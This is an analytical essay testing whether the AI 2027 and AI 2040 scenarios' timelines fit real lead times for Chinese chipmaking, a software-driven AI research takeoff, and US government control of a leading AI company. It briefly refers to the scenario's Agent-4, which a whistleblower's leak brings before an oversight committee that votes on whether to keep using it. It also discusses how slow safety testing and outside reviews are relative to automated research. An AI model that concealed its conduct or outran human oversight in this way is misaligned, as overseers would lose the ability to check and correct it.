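High-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's chip output more than logic dies do. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, enough for tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if Huawei got all of it. But Epoch AI thinks that with only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times the domestic memory supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11%.

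### The lithography forecast

To catch up, China would need its own lithography machines. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project worked with The Substrate, a newsletter, on *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. It forecasts when chipmakers will use Chinese machines for large-scale commercial production, which is much harder than building a working prototype.

The forecast uses the history of ASML, which dominates the market, as a clock. One method takes the time the world's industry needed and adds it to the date when China started. The other matches China's best current machine to an old ASML model and adds the years ASML needed from there:

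| Milestone | Method | Calculation | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV good enough for 7nm | Whole industry | 2002 + 30, or 2011 + 27 | 2032 to 2038 |
| | Matching machine | 2025 + 8, or 2025 + 11 | 2033 to 2036 |
| EUV good enough for 5nm | Whole industry | 2015 + 23, or 2021 + 23 | 2038 to 2044 |
| | Matching machine | 2025 + 12, or 2025 + 14 | 2037 to 2039 |

Immersion DUV machines put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. Chipmakers can reach 7nm with them by exposing the same layer of the chip several times.

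The timeline rests on only one precedent, ASML's, which is an obvious weakness. The forecast lists reasons why China might be faster. Its engineers know that ASML tried xenon in its light source and then changed to tin, so they can skip that step. They can also hire former ASML employees, take apart imported machines, buy parts second-hand, steal secrets and use AI in their research. But Chinese suppliers have less experience, and Chinese chipmakers have been reluctant to risk their production on domestic machines.

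One reader who replied to the AI Futures Project thought that avoiding ASML's dead ends must speed China up a lot, and suggested using ASML's records to measure the effect. Another wanted to adjust for the number of engineers with a square-root rule, under which four times as many people would work twice as fast. A third objected that a single example cannot set an upper limit on how long China would take, because it might never succeed.

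A stronger challenge came in July, when news broke that Aishengna had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. The machines did not refute the month-old forecast, though ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presented them as if they had. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) describes tools for 28nm chips that chipmakers are still testing, and the forecast had already mentioned a report that a Chinese 28nm machine might go into mass production in 2027.

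The news does justify a small correction to the forecast, which compares the expected 2027 machine to one ASML first shipped in 2009. If Aishengna's machine is that good in 2026, adding the six to nine years ASML and TSMC took to get from the 2009 machine to 7nm gives 2032 to 2035, a year earlier than before. Analysts at the bank UBS expect high-volume Chinese immersion DUV in two to five years and think EUV is unlikely within a decade (TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026)). Their DUV date is earlier partly because they do not require the machines to make 7nm chips.

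Toolmakers' own announcements need more caution. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the older state-backed toolmaker, says that over 90% of the key parts in its chipmaking machines are Chinese (DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026)). That is weak evidence of how many good wafers the machines can print in a day. China's EUV prototype can produce the light but has not made a working chip. Beijing wants chips from it by 2028, while people familiar with the project consider 2030 more realistic, according to Tom's Hardware.

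None of these dates helps DeepCent in 2027. Even on schedule, Aishengna would have built only about 25 machines by the end of that year, a seventh of the number of DUV machines China imported in four years. The chips in the Tianwan zone would therefore have to be made on equipment already in the country or come from abroad. The forecast matters far more for *Plan A*, which delays superintelligence until 2040. By then, if China takes roughly as long as ASML did, it would be making advanced chips on its own EUV machines, and American export controls would be much less effective.

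## Superintelligence within 2027 on existing computers

The central claim of *AI 2027* depends far less on construction than its chip and power figures do. OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August, a superintelligent AI researcher in November and artificial superintelligence in December. This progress takes nine months and comes mostly from improving software on computers OpenBrain already has.

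*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, defines these milestones. A company has a superhuman coder when 5% of its computing power could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all research work, including choosing experiments. A superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and a typical one. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best professionals at every mental task.

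### Software instead of factories

A company can make its AI more capable by using more computing power or by finding better algorithms and training data. Chipmakers need years to turn a better chip design into large numbers of chips, but a company can apply a better training method almost at once on its existing computers. If the improved AI then finds the next improvement faster, progress can speed up without anyone building a fab, getting a permit or connecting a power plant.

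In the scenario, OpenBrain's AI R&D progress multiplier rises from 4 in March 2027 to 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September. At 50, the company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress in about a week. Computing power, which accounts for about half of ordinary AI progress, still grows at its normal pace. Overall AI progress therefore speeds up by a factor of roughly the average of the multiplier and 1, or about 5 in June and 25 in September.

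The multiplier measures relative speed, so it cannot keep producing years of progress once the available improvements run out. Suppose human researchers halve the cost of training a given model every year. With a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before levelling off.

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume in their forecast that training computing power does not grow at all, which is a stricter assumption than the scenario's. Under that assumption, the takeoff could still happen if OpenBrain missed its 10 GW target.

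### How 118 years of work fits into ten months

Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate how long people alone would take to get from one milestone to the next with a fixed supply of chips. They divide that time by the multiplier, which rises along the way. The last column of the table is a simplified version of their calculation, in which the multiplier grows by a constant percentage for each year of human work completed.

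| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Median in the supplement | Multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone | Calendar time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 | 4 years | 5 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 | 25 | 19 years | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years | 2 months |
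| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 | 2,000 | – | – |

The steps add up to about ten months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's full simulation takes longer. Its median date for superintelligence is April 2028, four months after the scenario's December date, and its 80% range runs from June 2027 to after 2100. The range is so wide because the inputs are guesses. For example, people alone might need anywhere from 2.4 years to a million years for the last step. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

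Nearly all of the 118 years falls in the last two steps, so the forecast depends on how high the multiplier can go. If it were capped at 25, the first of those steps would take about nine months and the second nearly four years, and superintelligence would arrive in early 2032. With a cap of 10, superintelligence would arrive around 2039.

### Experiments, training and testing

A chip shortage is the most likely limit on the multiplier. Researchers test a new idea by training small models with it, then larger ones, and only the ideas that keep working go into the main training run. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a superhuman coder writes code about 100 times as fast as people do, but they put the multiplier at only 5 because researchers would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next.

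This is an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If coding takes up 80% of a project and becomes 100 times as fast, the project takes 0.2 + 0.8/100 = 0.208 of its original time, which makes it 4.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would make it only five times as fast. A multiplier of 250 would require the steps that don't get faster to take up less than 0.4% of the original time.

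Training is another source of delay, because large runs have often taken about three months. If OpenBrain needed a new run for each of the three milestones after the superhuman coder, the runs would fill all nine months from March to December. OpenBrain avoids this by updating its models every day and, in June, by choosing near-continuous reinforcement learning over new giant runs. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks.

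Real companies have relied on something similar. Lifland and Kokotajlo think OpenAI probably made GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 by training a single base model further in different ways. In February 2026 they estimated that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier. So AI improved a good deal in 2025 without substantially larger runs. OpenBrain's November step is harder to explain this way, because Agent-5 is partly a redesign based on research into how Agent-4 works, and may need more than further training.

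People decide how long testing lasts. In the scenario, the safety team studies Agent-3 for months while the company is already using it for research, and outside evaluators get one week with a smaller version before its public release. People need several days to check one day of Agent-3's work.

A real review gives some idea of the delay. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, concluded that Anthropic's models of July 15 had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review came out 16 weeks after that date. At OpenBrain's pace in September 2027, 16 weeks would bring about 16 years' worth of algorithmic progress, so a company that waited for such a review would give up most of its speed. A government could also slow a takeoff by limiting how much computing power goes to research, as the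 AI Futures Project proposed in November 2026 in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

### Can more researchers make up for scarce chips?

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the forecast fits well over a century of work into about a year by assuming very large speed-ups, even though some parts of research will be hard to accelerate.

Economists would describe the disagreement in terms of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, in this case research labour and computing power. If the elasticity is 1, every doubling of labour speeds up research by the same factor, however much labour there already is. If it is below 1, each doubling helps less than the last, and a fixed supply of chips limits the speed of research no matter how much labour is added. If it is above 1, labour replaces chips more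 easily and there is no such limit.

Suppose both inputs matter equally at first, the number of chips stays the same and labour grows by a factor L. The standard formula is:

speed-up = (½ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

At an elasticity of exactly 1, the speed-up is the square root of L.

In September 2027 OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed, equal to 15 million researchers. That is about 5,000 times OpenBrain's early 2026 staff of roughly 3,000 people.

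| Elasticity | Speed-up from 5,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 14 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 29 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 71 | none |

If the copies only add labour, the scenario's multiplier of 50 requires an elasticity of about 0.96. A modestly lower elasticity of 0.83 would give a multiplier of 14.

Data from AI companies have not settled the elasticity. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates it from the spending and staffing of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. The estimate is above 1 in the baseline model, but below 1 when the model accounts for frontier experiments having to grow along with AI models.

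One reply to the LessWrong essay argues that better researchers would also get more out of the same chips. Its rough guess is that the best employee at an AI company uses computing power about ten times more effectively than a typical one. By naive extrapolation, an AI that surpassed the best employee by twice the gap between the typical and best employees would use computing power 100 times more effectively than the best employee. The table leaves out this gain, which would act like a hundredfold increase in chips. The reply calls the extrapolation reasonable because the gains show no sign of levelling off among people, but nobody has observed a researcher that far beyond the human range.

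In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), the AI Futures Project also suggested that if a company would do much worse with much slower employees, it would do much better with faster, automated ones. The comparison is useful, but the two effects need not be the same size. At an elasticity of 0.67, employees who were 50 times slower would make research about 16 times slower, whereas employees who were 50 times faster would make it only three times faster. At an elasticity of 1, research would be about seven times slower or seven times faster.

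Researchers also disagree about how quickly ideas run out. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, from the research group Forethought, models software progress after AI has fully automated the research. It uses estimates of how much more efficient software becomes each time cumulative research effort doubles. If efficiency more than doubles each time, progress can keep accelerating without extra chips. The paper describes Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast as towards the aggressive end.

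METR's research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) reached a later date partly because it assumes that AI never takes over quite all of the work. The note adds that takeoff could be faster than the model predicts if superhuman research judgment made AI development far more efficient.

### The February 2026 dates

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In February 2026, they calculated that if this slower pace continued, the takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

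Simple arithmetic reproduces the result. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, the beginning and end of 2027 were 21 and 33 months away. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or December 2027 and July 2029. At the 75% pace that the group later estimated, the same calculation gives August 2027 and December 2028.

Lifland and Kokotajlo then set their forecasting model to produce the first pair of dates without a slowdown in growth. When they added slower growth in training computing power and human staff, the takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. They noted that the model ignores AI's help in designing chips, which would shorten the takeoff.

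A critic on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that the 65% overall figure came mostly from benchmark scores and datacenter construction, while AI's speed-up of research was at only 17% of the predicted level. At the time, this was a good reason to expect a later takeoff than the 65% implied.

AI Futures Project's model contained a similar assumption. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the forecast for full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because it assumed a smaller AI speedup of research before that point. In August 2026, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) still reported little change.

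### What changed in November

The new evidence came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

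Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's internal version of a general capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

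Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains why outsiders had missed the acceleration. Someone who saw only the public models could argue that there had been a single jump and the underlying pace had not changed. The unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain. Many forecasters had expected less, including the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

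The AI Futures Project had been just as far off. Its fastest model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026, which is what the group now infers from METR's figures. Lifland and colleagues then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight-line growth in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
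| Trend in how many of Anthropic's research tasks AI handles | Late 2027 |
| Growth in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| The group's model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The last date moves later when the group also requires the model to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. The methods agree fairly well, but all depend heavily on data from Anthropic, so an error in its figures could affect several at once. The August 2027 date for a superhuman AI researcher is now in the middle of the range.

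The December date has less support. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, but the scenario's superintelligence has to surpass them by a wide margin.

They also write that the present speed-up puts the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. But the scenario attributes half of AI progress to algorithms and half to computing power, which suggests a lead of about two months. On that split, an overall speed-up of 1.7 implies a multiplier of 2.4 on algorithmic progress, which the scenario reaches around January 2027.

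### Whether chips are already limiting research

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This finding bears directly on the dispute about chips, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and most of the evidence METR found most informative.

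*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much more productive researchers must be to produce the speed-up METR found. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Algorithms are only one part of progress, so doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve about two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally and the elasticity is 1, labour has to be four to nine times as productive. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate for today to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

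The match is encouraging for people who expect a fast takeoff, but it doesn't establish that the elasticity is 1, because Cotra assumes that value. If AI has made labour twelve times as productive, the multiplier of 2.4 fits an elasticity of 0.67, and the multiplier could never pass 4. If half of that gain only makes up for ideas getting harder to find, the remaining sixfold gain fits an elasticity of 1, which puts no ceiling on the multiplier. Staff may also overstate how much AI helps them, which would point towards the higher elasticity too.

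The next year should show which of these two cases is right. If labour becomes much more productive but progress stays at two or three times its old pace, chips are the limit. If progress reaches five times its old pace, as the scenario projects for June 2027, an elasticity as low as 0.67 is no longer credible.

The scenario's December date doesn't depend on any new factory, permit or grid connection, so the claim *fits* the lead times if continuous training can take AI through every milestone. If each milestone needs a new three-month training run, the claim is *tight*, with no slack, and one month of testing between runs would make it *break*.

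## Government control of an AI company within months

OpenBrain can improve its software without anyone's permission, but in *AI 2027* the US government gradually takes a share in running the company. Governments usually need years to regulate an industry. The scenario allows eight months:

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Route |
|---|---|---|
| February | After seeing Agent-2, OpenBrain's newest model, the White House sets extra security requirements | Change to an existing Defense Department contract |
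| July | Trailing AI companies push for immediate rules to slow OpenBrain, and fail | New law or agency rule |
| August | Officials plan to give rivals' datacenters to OpenBrain if the American lead is threatened | Defense Production Act |
| October | Company and government representatives start managing OpenBrain through a joint Oversight Committee | Expansion of the same contract |

In *AI 2027*, Congress plays little part in bringing OpenBrain under government control. Its members send subpoenas in October, and many say that stopping AI is their top priority, but none of the steps that bind OpenBrain requires their vote. The president could have gone further in February, when a staffer's memo offers him options up to full nationalisation, but his advisers talk him out of it and he settles for contract terms.

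### From a bill to a binding rule

Ordinarily, both chambers of Congress pass the same bill and the president signs it. Congress often leaves the details to an agency, which writes a draft rule and sends it to the White House for a review of up to 90 days. The agency then publishes the draft and takes public comments, often for 60 days. After answering them, it sends the final version for another review of up to 90 days. A major rule normally takes effect no sooner than 60 days after publication. These periods can add up to 300 days, not counting the time the agency spends writing.

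The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 16 rules in *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) and found that they took about four years on average, with a range of one year to nearly 14. *Workplace Safety and Health* (GAO, 2012) found that 58 standards the workplace safety agency had issued since 1981 took more than seven years on average. The fastest took 15 months.

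The closest existing model for AI incident reports is a rule on reporting cyberattacks. In March 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious attacks, and gave the cybersecurity agency CISA about three and a half years to write the rule. CISA published a draft in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version.

Congress can pass a law within weeks, but carrying it out can take much longer. Senators introduced the main pandemic relief package on March 19, 2020, and the president signed it eight days later. In 2024, the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's US business took 50 days from introduction to signature. The owner had 270 days to sell, but President Trump postponed the deadline several times, and the deal closed in January 2026, 21 months after the law passed.

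### State and EU laws

Several governments have now regulated advanced AI by the ordinary route:

| Law | Introduced | Signed or adopted | First duties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| EU AI Act, banned uses | April 2021 | June 2024 | February 2025 | 45 months |
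| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025 | 51 months |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses (original date) | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2026 | 63 months |

California was fast because lawmakers wrote the duties into the law itself. Developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, but they write the framework themselves, so no agency had to define a safe model first. Lawmakers had also already worked on a stricter bill, SB 1047, which reached the legislature in February 2024 and which the governor vetoed that September. Counting from February 2024, California needed 23 months.

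Illinois allowed between five and six months between signature and first duties, compared with about three in California. The governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that annual independent audits of large developers, which require outside auditors, begin only in 2028.

The EU's timetable slipped after the law passed because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, were not ready. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for these uses to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. On that timetable the first duties would start six and a half years after the Commission presented the bill.

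The US has no comparable federal law. Hashim, in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, expected the GAAIA bill to stall because House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a win before the 2026 midterm elections and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes a more ambitious discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even if the president signed it on 1 January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, seven months after superintelligence arrives in *AI 2027*.

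### Contracts, executive orders and emergency powers

A contract is the quickest way to bind a single company. The law on federal rulemaking exempts matters relating to contracts, so officials can agree new terms with a supplier without publishing a draft or waiting for comments. But under its standard terms for commercial services, the government can change a contract only with the supplier's written consent.

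In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the defence secretary said he would label it a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, and on March 26 a judge temporarily blocked much of this. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the weekend of Trump's order and revised the wording within days. So the government can change a contract in under a week if the company agrees, but may face a lawsuit if the company refuses.

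Federal agencies can start work on an executive order at once. In December 2025 an order set up a process for challenging state AI laws, and the Justice Department had a task force for this by January (Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*). A 2026 order on AI introduced a 30-day review period, which Dave Kasten, one of the policy specialists Hashim quotes, called a "reasonable compromise". Thirty days is very short for a government procedure, but at its June 2027 pace OpenBrain would make about a year of algorithmic progress in that time.

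An executive order can impose duties on private companies only if Congress has already given the president the power to do so. Presidents often look for that power in the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government require companies to fill its orders first, allocate scarce materials and facilities, and demand information about industry.

President Biden used the last of these powers for AI. His executive order of October 30, 2023 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to make companies report on very large training runs and their safety tests, and the White House said at the end of January 2024 that the requirement was in place. In September 2024, Commerce proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports and took comments until October. The rule was still unfinished when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

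The emergency demand therefore took three months, while the ordinary rule was unfinished after almost fifteen. Other fast precedents vary a good deal in how long they lasted:

| Year | Government action | Time to take effect | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | President Wilson takes over the railroads | 2 days | Government control until 1920 |
| 1952 | President Truman seizes the steel mills | Hours | The Supreme Court ruled against him after 55 days |
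| 2008 | The Federal Reserve rescues the insurer AIG in exchange for a 79.9% stake | Days | New chief executive within two days |
| 2020 | Order to General Motors to make ventilators, under the Defense Production Act | 12 days to a contract | First deliveries that month |
| 2021 | Emergency rule on Covid vaccination or testing at work | 57 days to publication | The Supreme Court blocked it ten weeks later |
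| 2025 | "Golden share" in US Steel | 67 days from the start of a new review | The president can veto some company decisions |
| 2025 | Government stake of about 10% in Intel | 15 days after Trump told its chief executive to resign | No seat on the board |

In the cases that lasted, either Congress had already granted the power or the company or its buyer needed something from the government. Wilson relied on a law that Congress had passed 16 months earlier. AIG needed cash to survive the week, and US Steel's Japanese buyer needed the president's approval. Truman had neither a law he was willing to use nor the steel companies' agreement.

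### The four steps of 2027

The February step fits real lead times. The Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in mid-2025, so a leading company could easily have a contract ready to amend. The contract takes longer to arrange than the security terms, which need only a short amendment to an agreement that both sides want to keep. OpenBrain wants to stay on good terms with the executive branch because only it can still stop the company.

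The terms may take longer to carry out than to sign. In May the contract gives staff two months to obtain security clearances, but the government may not be able to issue them that quickly.

The scenario's claim that regulation comes too late in July also fits institutional lead times. Even if the trailing companies had persuaded Congress to pass a law that month, an 18-month start-up period like the one in the SAFE draft would have lasted until January 2029. The scenario instead gives a political reason, that the president has already sided with OpenBrain. That reason is also needed, because the 2021 workplace rule shows that a determined administration can publish an emergency rule in about two months. Such a rule would have reached OpenBrain in September if officials had found a law to base it on.

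The August plan is a contingency plan, which officials can write in days, so it fits the timeline. Carrying it out would be much harder. OpenBrain has 20% of the world's computing power and American companies together have 70%, so raising OpenBrain's share to 50% would mean taking three-fifths of what its American rivals own. Congress let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953, so the government would have to argue that the remaining power to allocate "facilities" covers handing one company's datacenters to another. Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them, so the plan depends on the act being in force in 2027.

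The rivals would sue, as the steel companies did. But the Supreme Court took 55 days to rule in 1952, and at its September pace OpenBrain would make nearly eight years' worth of algorithmic progress in that time. It could get most of what it wanted from the machines before having to return them. Engineering might delay OpenBrain more than the courts would. Google's datacenters, for instance, run largely on Google's own chips, and OpenBrain would have to adapt its software to them.

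The October schedule is tight. Between the whistleblower's leak and the end of the month, the White House expands the contract and adds government members to the committee, which hears both sides on whether to stop using Agent-4 and votes 6–4 to continue. If the leak comes on October 1, officials have about 30 days. At the speed of the US Steel agreement, they would finish 37 days late, and at the speed of the Intel deal, 15 days early. They may have started before the leak, though, because the White House was already worried.

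OpenBrain has reason to sign because it wants the president's protection from its rivals and from Congress. It may also want the rivals' computers. The company's staff still limit what the government can get. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but backs down after employees protest. The government had a new chief executive in place at AIG within two days, but AIG was about to go bankrupt, whereas OpenBrain is the most valuable asset in the country's arms race.

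So *AI 2027* avoids most of the delay of regulation by having officials negotiate with one consenting company instead of regulating the industry. They need neither a new law nor public comments, and the terms bind nobody with an obvious reason to sue. But the committee has no authority over the trailing companies, and this approach works only if the leading company has a defence contract and wants to keep it. After the events of early 2026, that is no longer a safe assumption about every company that might be in the lead.

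### Plan A's steps from 2027 to 2040

*AI 2040: Plan A* cannot rely on one company's consent, because its aim is to slow every company in every country. The main dated steps, as listed by Hamamoto (2026) in *What Is AI 2040?*, are:

| Year | Step | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Congress passes an AI Transparency Act, which changes little | Fits |
| 2029 | Owners of large datacenters and their suppliers declare major chip purchases and sales | Fits |
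| 2029 | American and Chinese inspectors enter each other's datacenters | Tight |
| 2029 | All new training runs pause | Tight |
| 2030 | Research restarts, and companies make almost all of it public | Tight |
| 2032 | Countries cap the production of AI chips and robots | Tight |
| 2032 | Every American adult receives a "citizen's dividend" of $45,000 | Fits |
| 2035 | AI matches top human experts, and developers stop increasing its capabilities | Fits |
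| 2040 | Regulators loosen their requirements | Fits |

Each verdict is only about timing. Five members of the team put the chance of Plan A happening at between 3% and 15%, mostly for political reasons. Axios' *First look* (2026) also lists a gridlocked Congress as an obstacle.

The Transparency Act has all of 2027 to pass, and New York's RAISE Act went from introduction to signature in nine months. The Transparency Act's duties might not start until 2028 or 2029, but little in the scenario depends on them.

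The rest of the American programme begins when a new president takes office on January 20, 2029, and proposes the deal with China. By December each country is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI computing power, and most of the world has joined the arrangement, which Plan A calls the Consortium.

Declarations can use a fast route that presidents have used before. Biden's reporting requirement took 90 days under the Defense Production Act, and Plan A's first declarations cover similar information from companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. Within the first year, the count extends to every company with more than about 2,800, which takes more work but no new kind of legal authority. Both governments would also control where new chips go. Astral Codex Ten points out that similar controls already exist, and in the United States the new ones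 could build on export rules, which can take effect the day officials issue them.

The United States has been slow to let foreign inspectors into private buildings. It ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows international inspections of chemical plants, in April 1997. In October 1998 Congress passed a law requiring companies to cooperate, and the Commerce Department finished its rules at the end of 1999. Inspectors first entered commercial plants in 2000, three years after ratification.

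In a much faster case, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning medium-range missiles in December 1987, and by July 1988 Soviet inspectors had permanent posts outside a privately owned rocket plant in Utah. The plant's owner was a defence contractor, which made access easier to arrange. At that speed, inspectors could be in datacenters by December 2029 if the two countries signed an AI deal by the end of May, four months after the inauguration. The 1963 nuclear test ban was signed only eight weeks after President Kennedy gave a speech proposing talks, but earlier negotiators had spent five years on the subject. Missile talks also had a long history, and a deal on AI would start with much less. The inspectors would also need the monitoring devices, which developers have to start on by early 2027.

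*Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review, draws a gloomier comparison with the 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy. It describes that plan as not hopelessly far from working, but cites the time it took to get an actual nuclear deal as a reason to worry. The first treaty to limit nuclear weapons tests came 17 years after the proposal.

No existing law clearly lets a president order private companies to stop training AI models, so a training pause probably needs Congress. A bill moving at the speed of the TikTok law would pass 50 days after the inauguration. If companies then got the 270 days' notice that law gave, the pause would take effect on December 6, 2029. With the SAFE draft's 18-month start-up, it would begin in September 2030. The scenario's date holds only if Congress acts as fast as it did on TikTok in 2024 and the pause takes effect without rulemaking.

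Contracts might cover part of the gap. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes Plan A's expectation of "strong opposition" from the leading AI companies, which would rule out consent. Opinion has shifted a little since then. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support a deliberate slowdown, and in September Anthropic's chief executive published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". A few companies might agree to pause while Congress works. But one refusal would make the others hesitate, and China would be unlikely to accept a pause that American companies could leave.

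One reader who replied to the AI Futures Project asked why a government this worried would not take over the AI companies, citing the Defense Production Act, earlier nationalisations and Prohibition. None of these is as quick as it sounds. The act no longer lets the government requisition property. President Wilson could take over the railroads in two days only because Congress had authorised it the year before. Prohibition started 25 months after Congress voted for the constitutional amendment, including a year for the alcohol industry to close down.

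In 2030 the Consortium adopts Total Research Transparency. Companies keep the finished models private but publish their algorithms and let rivals and auditors see how they train. American law treats trade secrets as property, so companies could demand compensation or ask a court to suspend the rule. Even without lawsuits, an agency would have to define what counts as research, who gets access and what stays secret. If Congress passed the law in March 2029, as quickly as it passed the TikTok law, and the agency took about a year, like the fastest of the 16 rules GAO studied, the rule could apply from spring 2030. If the agency took four years, the average for those rules, it would apply from 2033.

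**Caps on chips and robots.** By 2032 the Consortium limits the growth of chip and robot production to fourfold a year. The United States may have 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, and companies bid for permits at around $200,000 per robot. The best precedent is the EU's carbon permit market, which the Commission proposed in October 2001 and which opened 38 months later, in January 2005. At that pace, a market opening by December 2032 would have to be proposed by October 2029, when the Consortium is still recruiting members.

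*Plan A by AI 2040* expects a limit on robots to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. China would lose its lead in robots under a per-person limit, and the United States would object to a limit based on the number each country already has. Governments would also have to agree on what a robot is. The review suggests leaving robots out of the first agreement and adding them a year or two later, which would remove them from the 2029 critical path.

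**Later steps.** The dividend is easier because the government already knows how to send people money. In 2020 the first pandemic payments reached bank accounts within about three weeks of the law being signed. By 2035 regulators would have had five years to write the rules for the second pause, a year more than the average GAO found for rulemaking.

The deal also has to last eleven years, until 2040. *Astral Codex Ten* compares it with the American–Russian START treaties and the Iran nuclear deal. The START treaties lasted a few decades in all, before Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the last one, New START, expired in 2026 after fifteen years in force. The Iran deal lasted barely two years. Eleven years is well within the range of past agreements between rival powers, although the range is wide.

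### Starting at home

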